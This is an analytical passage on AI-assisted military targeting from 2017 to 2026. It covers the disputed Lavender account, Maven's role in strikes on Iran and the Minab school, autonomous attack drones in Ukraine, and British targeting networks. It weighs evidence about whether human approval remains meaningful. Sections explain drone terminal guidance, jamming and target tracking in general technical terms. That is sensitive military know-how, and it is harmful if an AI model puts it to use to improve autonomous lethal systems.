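An army could have spent more than 20 seconds reviewing each name. At five minutes a name, 20 reviewers working eight-hour days would get through the whole list in about 19 days. Even if officers had to act quickly once they had located someone, having a list meant they could check much of the evidence beforehand. If the account is accurate, the reviews were short because of what commanders thought approval was for.

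The army denied the central claim, stating that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", said that this was not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Part of the disagreement may be about words, because a program that combines sources and ranks people could fit both descriptions. But the disagreement over the 20-second checks and the automatic acceptance of names is about what happened. The agreement of six insiders is substantial evidence, though outsiders cannot tell how common the practice was. The army has not released the records that would settle the question.

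### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American officials were unusually willing to talk about AI. GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* quotes a briefing in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had let his forces find and engage targets at "the speed of thought". On 11 March he said that AI tools did in seconds what had taken hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026).

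His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg that AI did the first screening of incoming data and produced "points of interest", which left analysts free to verify them, and that the tools did not make targeting decisions. Hawkins would not name any product, but unnamed people familiar with the operations said that the tools included Maven and that Claude had become central to the campaign (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). Anthropic, which declined to comment, was then in a dispute with the Pentagon because it would not drop contract terms against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported lethal operations within those limits, so the company too distinguished autonomous weapons from targeting aids.

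It is unclear how much difference the software made. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in 24 hours a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Cooper described the opening assault as nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003, before Maven existed. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things, and neither includes a method. The number of targets also depends on how many aircraft and missiles a force has in range.

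Officials told Bloomberg that staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Their account is better evidence of how long people spent on each target than the rate of strikes, about one every 86 seconds on the first day, because planners had chosen those targets beforehand and many people worked in parallel.

By early April American forces had attacked more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or some 340 a day. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. In the same article Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. His criticism is about strategy, but it also bears on control, because software that can always produce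 another list makes it easy to keep attacking after the better targets are gone.

Some uses were plainly defensive, such as warning aircrews of threats, where a false alarm does much less harm than a wrongly identified target. The Washington Institute cites Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, as saying that AI had cut the time for a threat warning to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

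### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of the dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, 156 people in all. Other totals range from "more than 150" to 175. Of the pupils killed, 73 were boys, though early reports said the school was for girls.

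The Pentagon began investigating the school strike in March and had not published its report by late November. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to wait until after the elections. Most public information about the inquiry comes from officials who described it to Bloomberg, whose article also appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Their account may be accurate, but the public cannot check it against the unpublished report.

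American responsibility is well supported, although Washington has not formally accepted it. Cooper linked the impact to an American attack when he appeared before the House of Representatives in May. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, here and in a second strike at Lamerd. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would use. The mission also concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, which it said "went beyond negligence".

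There is also strong evidence that the data was outdated. The building stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and one from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. Officials told Bloomberg that an analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

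NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old imagery, which did not show the school. But pictures from early 2019 should have shown it, since the walls and the pitch were there by then. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse, or people may have looked at them without noticing the school. The published accounts don't establish which of these failures occurred.

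The role of AI is much less certain. According to the officials, someone entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other candidates, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and relied on it too much. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

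In March, however, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed human mistakes in wartime. Craig Jones of Newcastle University thought that AI might have mistaken the school for a military target, according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. No evidence has since emerged to support his suggestion. The site had long been in the database, so no classifier had to recognise it. The March and September accounts are compatible if the fault lay in how people used Maven, since relying on a program for a check it does not make is also a human error. Headlines about an "AI kill chain" go further than the evidence. "Kill chain" is an old military term for the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

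Militaries made this kind of mistake before they had such software. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence staff had put the wrong address on a target, and the databases meant to protect embassies still listed the Chinese one at its former site. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from unchecked false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error".

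Another cause at Minab was staff cuts. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. No member of such a team reviewed the school. The review was not mandatory but had become routine, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake. The Pentagon made the cuts by explicit decision, but some of the remaining staff assumed that software was doing the checking. That assumption looks more like drift, because nobody seems to have decided that Maven should take over the job.

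### When approval is nominal

Maven is a decision-support system that no official definition of an autonomous weapon would cover. It cannot release a weapon, and Cooper says that humans make the final decision.

A stronger argument for leaving Maven out of the record of autonomy creep is that commanders have always approved target lists that others drew up. A general in 2003 did not examine the photographs behind every target. He relied on his staff, who relied on analysts, some of whom were wrong. If approving a subordinate's list counts as human control, approving a list from Maven could count too.

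The comparison holds only if people did the earlier work. An analyst who nominates a building has looked at it and can answer questions about it, and a colleague may object. Software that takes over the searching and ranking removes some of those people, so whoever gives final approval has to do more of the checking. Feldstein describes the time that operators have to review a target as "exceedingly small". Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that approval could become "a mere formality", according to Klare. Stop Killer Robots similarly objects that the line between recommending a strike and carrying it out has become "dangerously thin". Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised the concern again at a hearing in Washington in September.

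The risk they describe could be measured. A reviewer's approval is useful if it stops attacks that would otherwise go ahead. In the Lavender account, if one name in ten was wrong and officers checked only the target's sex, removing the officers would have changed very little. An army could record how often reviewers reject a proposal, though a low figure might just mean that the software was accurate. A better test would be to add known false targets to the list during exercises and count how many the reviewers approve. The 1990s experiments on automation bias used a similar method, and people missed many of the faults. None of the armed forces discussed here has published such a result for its targeting software.

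Decision-support systems therefore belong in this history when the person approving a target lacks the time or the independent evidence to refuse. Maven works as a searchable filing system when a team spends an hour on each building, but it comes close to selecting targets itself, subject to a human veto, when the person approving has 72 seconds and no other source. The American directive does not distinguish between these uses, because a human approves the target in both. The accounts of Maven's founding memo and its 2026 successor also don't mention a minimum time for each target or a limit on how many one person may approve.

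### Software that checks

The same technology could improve review. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. One unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures. The idea is sound, and parts of it don't need machine learning. A program can compare the date of a database entry with the date of the newest satellite image, and block any target whose entry nobody has reviewed since the site changed.

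Minab is a good example of what such a tool could do. The warning existed by 2019 in a system that did not share data with the one that mattered, and Maven is designed to connect separate systems. Software could have searched every intelligence archive for each of 1,000 targets, which no person could have done. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study, argued in July 2026 that decision-support systems can speed up military planning while preserving its quality and human judgement. Its two case studies cover ammunition supply and air mission scheduling, and they describe what the tools could achieve, so they only modestly support the claim about targeting.

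Whether target checking improves depends on what armed forces ask for. Lewis says they rarely request features to prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". They could use the time Maven saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. In Iran, American forces attacked more targets, and the checking tool came after the strike on the school. A checking tool can also make the original problem worse if staff take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound. Some at Central Command were apparently making that assumption before the tool existed.

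Between 2017 and 2026, software took over much of the work of finding, ranking and matching targets, and some of its criteria came from training examples rather than from engineers. It could propose targets across whole theatres of war, including buildings, vehicles and, according to the disputed account of Lavender, named people. A person still approved each attack, but in some cases had less time and fewer colleagues to catch a mistake.

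## Drones that choose targets in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Maven and Lavender propose targets to people at a desk, but in Ukraine engineers have put target-recognition software into the weapons, mostly because jamming kept cutting pilots off from their drones. Both armies now routinely use it to finish attacks that a pilot has begun. In the summer of 2026, New Scientist and The New York Times each reported that drones had killed people without an operator choosing the target.

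### How jamming created the demand

The typical small attack drone in this war is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a quadcopter with an explosive charge. The pilot watches video from its camera through goggles and steers it into the target. In the basic version, the pilot finds the target, judges what it is and can turn the drone away at the last second, as long as the radio link holds.

The radio link between pilot and drone is weakest near the target, when the pilot most needs it. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a pilot is 10 kilometres from a tank carrying a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, the drone receives both signals at the same strength halfway there. At 500 metres from the tank, the drone is 19 times as far from the pilot as from the jammer, so the jamming is about 360 times stronger than the pilot's signal. Hills, trees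 and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

Ukrainian officers and manufacturers claim that Lima, a Ukrainian jamming system, neutralises 70 to 95 per cent of radio-controlled drones in its area, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine seeks response to new Russian air offensive*. No independent source has verified this claim. The Royal United Services Institute reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, which presumably includes failures caused by pilot error and technical faults as well as jamming.

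Autonomy was one of several ways around jamming. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. These drones trail a cable that nobody can jam, which gives the pilot a picture and full control until impact, though the cable limits their range and can snag. From 2025 Russia also used mesh networks, in which drones relay each other's signals. So jamming explains why both armies wanted new technology, but it doesn't fully explain why they wanted software that picks targets.

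### The pilot locks a target and the drone completes the attack

Terminal guidance, onboard steering in the last part of a flight, can work without software that identifies the target. The pilot places a box over a vehicle on the screen. The software stores the pattern inside the box, finds the closest match in the next picture, measures how far that match is from the centre and steers to correct the difference. It repeats this many times a second and can continue after the radio link is lost.

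Tracking a target is harder at long range. With a camera 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, a 6-metre vehicle is about 33 pixels long at 100 metres but only 7 at 500 metres. With only 7 pixels, a tracker can easily switch to a bush or another vehicle. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover the last 500 metres in 25 seconds, far less than a HARM missile's flight time. The pilot still chooses the individual target, but if the link fails, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a civilian appears. Fighter pilots have long accepted the same limit with homing missiles, so this stage fits the argument for continuity fairly well.

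Until 2026, drones had used machine vision on a large scale only to stay locked on a target that an operator had already chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation.

Most claims about hit rates come from people who sell or promote the technology. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes the TFL-1, a module that fits onto other firms' drones. The company says it costs from $150 and raises hit rates two to five times, Hindustan Times reports. In a 2025 study of Ukrainian drones, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS gave a rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A fivefold gain is impossible for any pilot who already hits more than one time in five. But the module would be worth buying even if the claims were badly exaggerated. At $150, it adds 15 per cent to the price of a $1,000 drone, so it pays for itself if it raises hits from 20 in a hundred to more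 than 23.

In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, announced their first large test of these modules under one set of rules. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Companies had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven companies passed and won a recommendation for procurement, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). The test applied a pass mark rather than measuring a hit rate, and a module that hit half the time would have had an even chance of passing.

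The ministry's account of the test is ambiguous about what the person decides. According to its statement, relayed by Censor.NET's *Міноборони та Brave1 випробували дрони з ШІ-донаведенням*, each drone had to detect the vehicle as well as lock onto it, and a human makes "the decision on use". RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* (2026) reports that military units will decide for themselves when to use the function on a mission. A person could decide to use it without choosing the target, which hardly matters on a test range with one vehicle but would matter on a road with three.

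In the same statement, the ministry said that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting number, and part of the rise may be due to better record-keeping. Drone crews log their missions in the Mission Control system, where monthly records rose more than ninefold over the same nine months, to 1.8 million, according to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026). If the ministry counts AI-guided hits from these records, their share of all attacks may barely have changed. Drone operators reported over 3 million strike missions between March and the end of September, so even 30,000 AI-guided hits would be only about 1 per cent of the total.

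### The drone suggests targets

The next stage adds a trained classifier that outlines and labels objects in the video. The pilot still chooses whether to accept one or ignore them all but, like a Maven operator, may miss objects the software has not outlined, especially when watching several drones or when only a few seconds remain before the link fails.

It is hard to tell how common this is. Ukrainian forces use more than 70 types of AI and machine-vision system to attack targets, and Brave1's online marketplace offers 46 AI products, including modules for target recognition, terminal guidance and image stabilisation. The ministry has not published a breakdown by function. Claims about this stage are more about recognising targets than hitting them. A Ukrainian specialist interviewed in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) said that good detection systems recognise objects much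 better than people do, but he cited no test. He also thought decoys would offer limited protection, because developers can retrain a model quickly.

The war produces huge numbers of examples for retraining models. Companies can train and test models on combat data through the Brave1 Dataroom, and the ministry's Avengers initiative provides further data sets, according to LB.ua's *Питання не в тому, як досягти 100% автономності* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) mentions that Britain has signed its own agreement to use Ukrainian battlefield data. In March 2026 the ministry launched a Defence AI Centre called A1 with British government support (24 Kanal, *Міноборони робить ставку на ШІ у війні*, 2026). An A1 official told LB.ua that AI is used throughout the kill chain, including in damage assessment. The centre measures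 its contribution against a national goal of "destroying" 50,000 Russian personnel a month.

Combat footage is realistic, so training on it helps with classifiers that fail outside their training conditions. But much of the footage shows what pilots decided to attack, and a model trained on this biased sample can reproduce their mistakes as well as their skill. The training data will also contain few examples of soldiers surrendering, or of vehicles that a pilot inspected and left alone, unless someone collects them deliberately.

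Intercepting other drones is easier for software. RBC-Ukraine reports that an interceptor's operator locks onto an incoming Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, and the interceptor then flies at it on its own. Because the target is uncrewed, the operator's remaining choices carry much less moral weight.

### What recovered Russian drones contain

Russia's best-known loitering munition is the Lancet, made by ZALA. An operator picks the target on video, often with a reconnaissance drone watching from above, and the Lancet can stay locked on it during the dive. In 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported that recovered Lancets contained an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer suited to processing images. One would expect such a computer in a weapon that tracks a target its operator has marked, but the same computer could also run software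 that selects the target.

The Lancet is still common. Ukraine's air force reported destroying 719 of them in September 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukrainian Forces down some 4,700 aerial targets, over 48,000 drones in Sept*, 2026), but that figure does not show how Russian crews guided them. Russian tallies of Lancet hits rely on published videos, and crews have little reason to publish videos of misses.

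Ukraine's military intelligence agency says that the V2U, a Russian drone, can fly and select targets autonomously. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* lists parts the agency found in it, including an Nvidia Jetson Orin board, an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller and many Chinese components. The V2U compares its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain, so it can navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals.

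A Jetson Orin can match terrain, track a marked vehicle or search for targets, so finding one in a wreck does not show which it was doing. The V2U's wireless adapter is a type of part that usually has a short range, and it may only have loaded data before launch, but it means the drone was not completely without a radio. Investigators need the software to establish that a drone selected its own targets. Ukrainian intelligence has also found a Jetson Orin in the S-71M, a cruise missile, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

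Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, said Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 could recognise and track some targets, but that the extent of Russia's use of AI was hard to assess, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. The specialist LB.ua interviewed said Ukrainians learn of a new Russian device every two or three weeks, but he still hesitated to call Russian use of AI widespread.

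### Ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode"

At the last stage, people choose only an area, a time and perhaps a type of target, and the drone selects and attacks targets itself. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukraine had tried this in combat two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's website lists the article as *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a title that states the claim as fact.

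Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) repeats an account that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, gave a magazine at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in "Terminator mode", with no video feed or control link. In this mode, he said, "everything it sees will be killed". By his account, crews later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck.

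Kokhanovskyy's word is the only public evidence that no operator took part. He has not released flight logs, software or wreckage. The drones had no video link, which made them autonomous but also meant that nobody saw the attacks, so the evidence for the deaths is weaker too. The crews inferred the cause from what they found afterwards, on a front where artillery and other drones were killing people every day. Footage of the same spot from shortly before the attack would have made that inference much stronger.

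Kokhanovskyy sells drones and had a reason to exaggerate. He also had a reason to keep quiet, since Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. Such an admission would usually make him more credible, but it adds little here because other officials at the event said the government was discussing with companies how to relax the ban. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, as Gerald Mako notes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). An earlier Small Wars Journal item, *Line Crossed?* (2026), says the manufacturer "confirmed" the killings, which is misleading because he is the only person making the claim.

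If his account is true, the ten drones hit at most three separate targets, two soldiers and a truck, which is about the rate piloted FPV drones achieve. AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. That is plausible, but the company could also have stopped because of the law or a lack of orders.

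### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators had hardware to examine in the other case. On 6 July 2026, about six Molniyas, small fixed-wing Russian drones, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

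The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators told its reporters that the drone had chosen its final target without an operator, but their evidence varies in strength.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas for an operator's link, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody was steering or watching by radio | The drones could have flown to stored coordinates |
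| Jetson Orin boards in recovered drones | The drones could run recognition software | The boards may only have handled navigation |
| Terrain images on an unencrypted board | The drone could navigate by camera | Whether it selected targets |
| Code that lists types of target | Its developers meant it to find and attack them | What the fatal drone's software picked |

The Ukrainians also cited the drones' arrival in waves, but piloted or pre-programmed drones can arrive in waves too. The code is the most important evidence because it distinguishes a drone that looks for a target from one that flies to a point on a map. Nvidia identified its boards from the newspaper's photographs, which confirms the hardware but not the software.

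Another gap is that, according to Meduza, reporters saw the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The argument therefore rests partly on the inference that the fatal drone was like the others. That is reasonable, because the drones were silent, of the same type and flying together. Ukrainians had also found similar wreckage without antennas before the attack, so they did not invent the explanation to fit these deaths. The evidence that nobody was operating the drone is good, and much better than the evidence for the 2024 test, but it would be stronger if specialists from outside Ukraine published their own analysis of the code.

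The reports differ on how much the software chose. The Insider reports that operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station, where its software selected an object, probably the propane tanks. Hindustan Times describes operators sending it to an area without designating a target. In the first account, people chose to attack a civilian petrol station and the software selected which part of it to hit. In the second, the drone worked more like the Harpy, but targeted fuel tanks instead of radars.

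Neither version includes evidence that the drone selected the three people. It failed to get round a building on the way to something else, which a piloted drone or an artillery shell might also have done. A pilot with a working link might have steered clear or aborted the attack, so the absence of an operator may have contributed to the deaths, but nobody has shown that it caused them. Bondar describes the incident in suitably narrow terms, as the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

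### Open choices under pressure

Both governments have mostly been open about wanting more autonomy. Ukraine's ministry tested terminal guidance against published criteria and recommended particular makers. Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister for six months until President Zelensky dismissed him on 17 July 2026, said afterwards that "robots and drones should fight wherever possible", according to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*. NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте* reports that in the same interview he named autonomous systems that attack targets as the next stage of the war. He also disclosed that Ukraine was using Russian-occupied Crimea to test systems that select targets independently. In Russia, the deputy defence minister Dmitry Shcherbinin gave an interview to Sotak (2026), titled *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства*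 ("AI has already become a factor in military superiority").

These choices are deliberate and have stated reasons, and the main reason, saving soldiers' lives in a war for national survival, is serious. Military need explains the record very well up to terminal guidance, since autonomy appeared first in the last few hundred metres of flight, where jamming cut the pilot's link to the drone.

It fits less well after that, because Ukraine's official position has not changed to match its tests. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Штучний інтелект допоможе швидше і якісніше ухвалювати рішення на полі бою* reports that Danylo Tsvok, who runs A1, said the aim was effectiveness, not "100% autonomy", and that a person should make the final decision. That is compatible with the Crimean tests only if the tests are an exception or the "final decision" can mean the decision to launch. Bode and Huelss would expect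 this gap between wording and practice.

Mako fears that American commanders facing jamming will similarly come to treat removing the human as a practical necessity before their superiors have approved it. In Ukraine, units decide when to use automatic guidance, and a software update could remove the human without any new purchase for a ministry or parliament to examine.

The specialist LB.ua interviewed thinks no one can control the move towards autonomy. He compares it to the Manhattan Project and argues that Russia will develop autonomy whatever other countries agree. He is right that Ukraine cannot count on Russian restraint. But if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, a Ukrainian company could already send out drones to search and kill in 2024, and two years later such drones were still being tested. The ban, poor performance or soldiers' own caution must have slowed their development.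 TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told an interviewer that "humanity is losing control", though his own forces remain among the people best placed to keep it.

Between 2022 and 2026, small drones began to routinely fly the final approach to a target themselves. In tests and in at least one Russian attack that is well supported by evidence, they also selected the target. Pilots usually gave up control for only seconds, but in the reported autonomous attacks they had no control after launch. Nobody has disclosed the area those attacks covered, and the claimed targets included people. More of the criteria for choosing targets came from training examples, many of them recorded in the same war.

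## British programmes and policy, 2018 to 2026

British ministers cite the war in Ukraine as a main reason for buying autonomous systems. Before 2022, much of Britain's work was experimental. It involved sensors that classified objects and small drones that flew together over test ranges. By 2026, British troops in Estonia had a network that helped them find and attack targets, and the government had promised more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years. In May 2026, a minister suggested that people might sometimes have to leave the choice of target to machines.

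### Sensors and swarms

In 2018 British soldiers tested a surveillance system called SAPIENT in a mock battle in Montreal. The ministry's research laboratory had developed it to spare soldiers from watching many camera feeds at once. Each SAPIENT sensor has its own processor, which detects and classifies objects. The sensor sends a short message giving an object's position, its likely type and a confidence figure, instead of video. A central program combines the messages, can direct a sensor to look again, and alerts a person.

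Combining sensors can turn several weak clues into a strong one. In an invented example, an airfield's sensors detect ten birds for every drone, so the odds that a new object is a drone are 1 to 10. If a radar reading is four times as likely to come from a drone as from a bird, the odds rise to 4 to 10. A camera reading that is five times as likely to come from a drone raises them to 20 to 10, or a 67 per cent chance. This multiplication works only if the sensors make their mistakes independently. If a large gliding bird looks like a drone to both, the camera reading raises the calculated odds without adding information. The same error occurs in larger networks when two reports that look separate come from one source.

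SAPIENT does not fire weapons, and the ministry later adopted it for counter-drone systems. Drone Wars UK's *MoD AI projects list shows UK is developing technology* nevertheless describes software that identifies targets as an important step towards weapons that operate without human control. The objection to Burt's forecast about drones also applies here, because an alarm that detects drones over an airfield is useful even if nobody connects it to a gun.

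In February 2019 the defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised squadrons of swarming drones that could confuse and overwhelm enemy air defences, and expected them to be ready by the end of that year. In January 2021 the ministry instead reported a trial in which the company Blue Bear and its partners flew 20 drones of five types at once over a range in Cumbria. Three operators were each in charge of about seven drones, too many to steer by hand, so they had to assign tasks and leave the flying to software.

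In April 2023, Britain, the United States and Australia held a joint trial in Wiltshire in which a mixed swarm detected and tracked military vehicles. Engineers retrained the recognition software while the drones were in the air and exchanged models between the three countries. The drones attacked nothing, but such retraining complicates weapon approval because a drone could identify targets using criteria learned after take-off, which nobody could have tested beforehand.

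The RAF still had no attack swarm seven years after Williamson's promise. In *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, published by the UK Government in June 2026, ministers promised to bring the StormShroud drone into service that year. StormShroud jams enemy radar to protect crewed jets, which is one of the tasks Williamson described, but it does not attack anyone.

### From strategy to "kill web"

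The ministry published its Defence AI Strategy in June 2022, alongside the policy that requires context-appropriate human involvement. It also set up the Defence AI Centre to develop software that all three services could use. According to Breeze's *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence* (2023), the strategy's foreword described possible uses of AI by a soldier within a command network, in managing supplies, and in directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The command network has since become the largest of these projects.

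The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, led for the government by three outside experts, recommended delivering a Digital Targeting Web in 2027. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* puts the initial funding at £1 billion and describes the review's aim as making the armed forces "ten times more lethal".

One of the three reviewers, General Sir Richard Barrons, told the Commons Defence Committee that he regretted the word "targeting" and preferred "digital kill web", because the system is the whole structure of command. In his evidence, quoted in Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), he said that satellites, aircraft, drones, ships, vehicles, mobile phones and databases would all send information to a secure cloud. Software would assemble it into a picture of the battlefield, rank the targets and allocate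 each one to a weapon from any service or to a cyber-attack.

Military planners call the three parts of such a system sensors, deciders and effectors. In older arrangements, each sensor often served one weapon, as a Patriot battery's radar serves its launchers. Ten sensors paired this way with ten weapons give ten possible pairings, but if every sensor can serve every weapon there are 100, and the best one changes as aircraft move and launchers run out of missiles. Barrons thinks that nobody could manage the Web without AI. This is plausible for allocating weapons, which software can do without knowing much about the target. Deciding what is a target is a separate job, even though the same system does both.

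### ASGARD in Estonia

Project ASGARD is the British Army's part of the Web. The ministry announced it in October 2024 and tried elements of it in Estonia in May 2025, during an exercise to which Britain sent more than 2,500 soldiers and 300 vehicles. British forces stationed in Estonia now use it. The system links surveillance, including information from space and cyber operations, with artillery, long-range missiles, aircraft and single-use drones. The Army calls this way of fighting "recce-strike", meaning that the same network finds and attacks targets.

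According to the UK Government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), ASGARD is reducing the time that troops in Estonia need to detect a target, decide and strike. The plan does not give the times before and after ASGARD's introduction, or the number of wrongly identified targets. Exercise organisers can measure both, because they know where every vehicle is and which side it belongs to.

In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop software for the "decide" stage over four years. They include the American firm Anduril, the German firm Helsing and the British firm QinetiQ. Drone Wars UK summarises the five areas of work in the tender:

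- checking data and recording where they came from
- automated workflows and ready-trained models
- the applications that people use
- computing and storage close to the fighting, where connections are poor
- training and technical advice.

The value of these contracts is unclear. Drone Wars UK found some indications that they total between £180 million and £216 million, and others that this is the amount for each of the five areas. £216 million is exactly £180 million plus 20 per cent value added tax, so the two figures are probably the same sum. At £180 million for each area, the total would be £900 million, more than twice what the government plans to spend on ASGARD by 2030. A single total is therefore more likely, although a framework contract sets a maximum that nobody is obliged to spend.

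### Where approval sits

In the published descriptions, a person decides whether to act on the software's proposal. The tender refers to "decision-support", and Barrons described AI "supervised by clever people". A commander using the Web would therefore approve an attack after software had assembled the evidence, ranked the target and suggested a weapon. An officer using Maven is in much the same position, and human approval is a weak check in either system if the person has little time and no other source of information.

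British documents are less specific than the American accounts of Maven. The Investment Plan refers repeatedly to "deciders" without saying who they are. Neither the plan nor the published parts of the tender set a minimum time for reviewing a target or a limit on how many one person may approve. The Army may have such rules in classified orders.

Queen Mary's legal criticism concerns this stage. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, which takes human judgement, according to the university's commentary. This argument allows for software that gathers the evidence, but it means that an attack isn't lawful merely because somebody pressed a button. It also means that what counts as feasible may depend on how fast commanders choose to work.

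The computing close to the fighting matters most for whether people will keep approving attacks. The tender links this work to places with limited or intermittent connections and calls it essential for "autonomous operations at the edge". A drone that loses its link there could return, finish an attack that a person had begun or, as in the Ukrainian tests, pick a target itself. No public evidence shows that ASGARD includes the last option, but the Army could probably add it by changing software and orders, without buying anything new.

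### "When required"

In late May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, attended a drone industry summit in Riga. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* quotes him as saying that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". His reason was that adversaries would not care about having a human in the loop.

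Carns insisted this was consistent with government policy. He said Britain had strict rules on autonomous weapons and "we'll stick to them". He also pointed out that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. He did not name one, but the description fits the radar-guided Brimstone.

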